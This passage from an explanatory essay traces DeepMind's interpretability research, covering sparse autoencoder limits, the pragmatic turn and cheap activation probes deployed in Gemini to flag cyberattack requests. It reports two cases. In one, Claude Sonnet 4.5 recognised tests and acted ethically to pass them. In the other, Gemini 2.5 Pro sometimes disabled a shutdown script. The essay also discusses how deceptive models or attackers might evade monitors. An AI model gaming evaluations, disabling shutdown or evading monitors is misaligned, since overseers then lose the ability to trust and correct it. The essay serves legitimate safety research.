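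- A probe that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

An ordinary probe also did worse when it received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information the task required. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may have combined many smaller ones, or the concept may exist and the autoencoder missed it. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

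The autoencoders did help the researchers notice accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also detect such problems. Nanda co-authored both studies. His team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing its own disappointing results and similar ones elsewhere.

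*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2026, helps explain the trouble. Its experiments included artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

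There is still a case for using sparse autoencoders. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued the same year that the bad results mostly concern concepts researchers already know, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Their point fairly limits what the DeepMind test established, because the probe won on a task where people already knew what to look for. The original hope was to find things nobody had thought of. Researchers can label thousands of harmful requests and train a probe on them, but they have no comparable set of examples of a future model's hidden aims.

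### Lower expectations

The following month, DeepMind researchers set out the company's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They kept the central idea of the argument from deception, that honest and deceptive behaviour should come from different internal computations. If interpretability fully succeeded, developers could exhaustively check a model for misalignment just before releasing it.

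But interpretability was "very far" from giving the confidence that such a decision would need. The most ambitious hope, called enumerative safety, is to understand everything relevant inside a model and so justify the claim that it will stay safe even in unfamiliar situations. The researchers thought this was probably impossible with current techniques. They suggested identifying the situations where misalignment would be most dangerous and developing methods for those. The company kept interpretability in its plans as one source of evidence, not as proof that a model is safe.

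Nanda went further in 2025, arguing that interpretability would not reliably detect deception in very advanced systems. He had once believed it was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He told Wiblin that the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead, and that no single approach could guarantee alignment.

His main reason was that it is hard to prove something is absent. Researchers who find no signs of deception may have missed them, and they do not know whether they would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. Models seem to combine some tidy mechanisms with a huge number of messy special rules, and existing tools mostly explain the tidy part. A capable model might also learn to evade the tools, as the alignment team had warned in 2022. Nanda thought people were right to distrust behavioural tests but had not judged interpretability as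 strictly. He was less sure what would happen if AI systems did large amounts of interpretability research.

He still wanted the research to continue, because imperfect methods can be useful together if they fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and a probe misses 50%. If their failures are independent, both miss only

0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10,

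or 10%. If the probe misses everything that the other monitor misses, it adds nothing, and the figure stays at 20%. A fairly weak probe can therefore be worth having, but how much it helps depends on something that is hard to measure for a model that may be trying to fool both.

### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind formed an applied interpretability team in 2025. That December, its mechanistic interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes a move away from "complete reverse-engineering" towards whatever methods make progress on problems that matter for AGI safety. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. The obstacles it listed included superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the kind of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues had found, which makes it hard to get clear results from experiments that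 change a model's activations.

Models had changed too. The older methods mostly explain how a model produces one token, but by 2025 the interesting behaviour often came from long chains of written reasoning and from agents that act over many steps. The model picks each token partly at random, and that token affects everything that follows, which makes the computation much harder to trace.

The team now wanted every project to have a "proxy task", a measurable test on existing models that would indicate progress on a problem with future ones. This resembles the alignment team's older requirement of a theory of change, but it adds a way to tell if a project is failing. The team thought it would have learned much more from its year of work on sparse autoencoders if it had used proxy tasks from the start. It also recommended trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading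 the model's reasoning.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind said one of its aims was now to find out, after a model has done something harmful, whether it was scheming or merely confused. This needs evidence about a single incident, which is much easier to get than proof that a model has no bad intentions anywhere. The aim also preserves one of the hopes from the 2022 survey, that clear evidence of a dangerous model could persuade people outside the safety team to act.

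A case from Anthropic shows why people wanted interpretability and how little of it may be needed. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

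This is the best support so far for part of the alignment team's argument, because ordinary testing gave a misleading result and changing the model's activations helped correct it. It is not evidence that the model had a secret long-term aim. The direction might have contained something that made the model behave worse, which would inflate the 8%, although the DeepMind team did not think it did. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction.

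In another case, DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers explained this by reading the model's written reasoning, with no need to look inside it. They concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown was more important. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

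### Two kinds of critic

The Gemini case fits an objection in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay responding to Nanda's list of 20 ways the field might help. The essay argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it, especially preventing deceptive alignment. It also objects that most mechanistic interpretability was not even intended to be useful at the time.

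The DeepMind team came to accept much of this, since it now tries simpler methods first. But the Claude case is a counterexample to the broad version of the claim. The obvious alternative to changing a model's activations is making tests more realistic, but models are likely to get better at recognizing that they are being tested. The DeepMind researchers could not think of another method they expected to work better in that case.

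Other critics thought the team had become too practical. One reader of the December post argued that nobody could have written a theory of change for Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution before they existed, and that insisting on results within ten years discourages important discoveries. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity and acknowledged disagreement about how many, but thought too many people in the field were already doing so. When asked whether it was giving up, the team said that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI safe.

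### Probes in Gemini

Probing, the simplest of these methods, has since reached a commercial product. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their research had informed Google's use of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The probes are meant to identify users who want help with cyberattacks, which is difficult because people who defend computer systems often ask very similar questions.

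A company can also use a second language model to check every prompt, but that may double its costs if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it uses activations that Gemini has to compute anyway. The best probes made about as few errors as a language model checking the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The main technical problem was length. The researchers trained the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones would have cost more than ten times as much. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 5 and each harmless token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. Ten harmful tokens in a prompt of 50 give

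(10 × 5 − 40) / 50 = 0.2,

so the probe flags the prompt. The same ten tokens in a prompt of 10,000 give an average of −0.99, and the attack gets through. Kramár and colleagues replaced the overall average with methods that respond to the most suspicious part of the text. The version they selected calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

They also combined the probe with a language model. The system allows prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and lets the language model decide the rest. It consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of the prompts and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Nanda had recommended this kind of layered defence. The probes are much closer to those of the AlphaZero study than to the circuits found in Chinchilla.

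The deployment is good evidence that reading activations can make a model safer to offer to the public. It is only indirect evidence about deception, because the probes test for bad intentions in the user, which Gemini has no reason to hide. The closest comparison to a deceptive model is an attacker who keeps changing a prompt until it gets past the monitor, and the new methods did not significantly reduce the success of such attacks.
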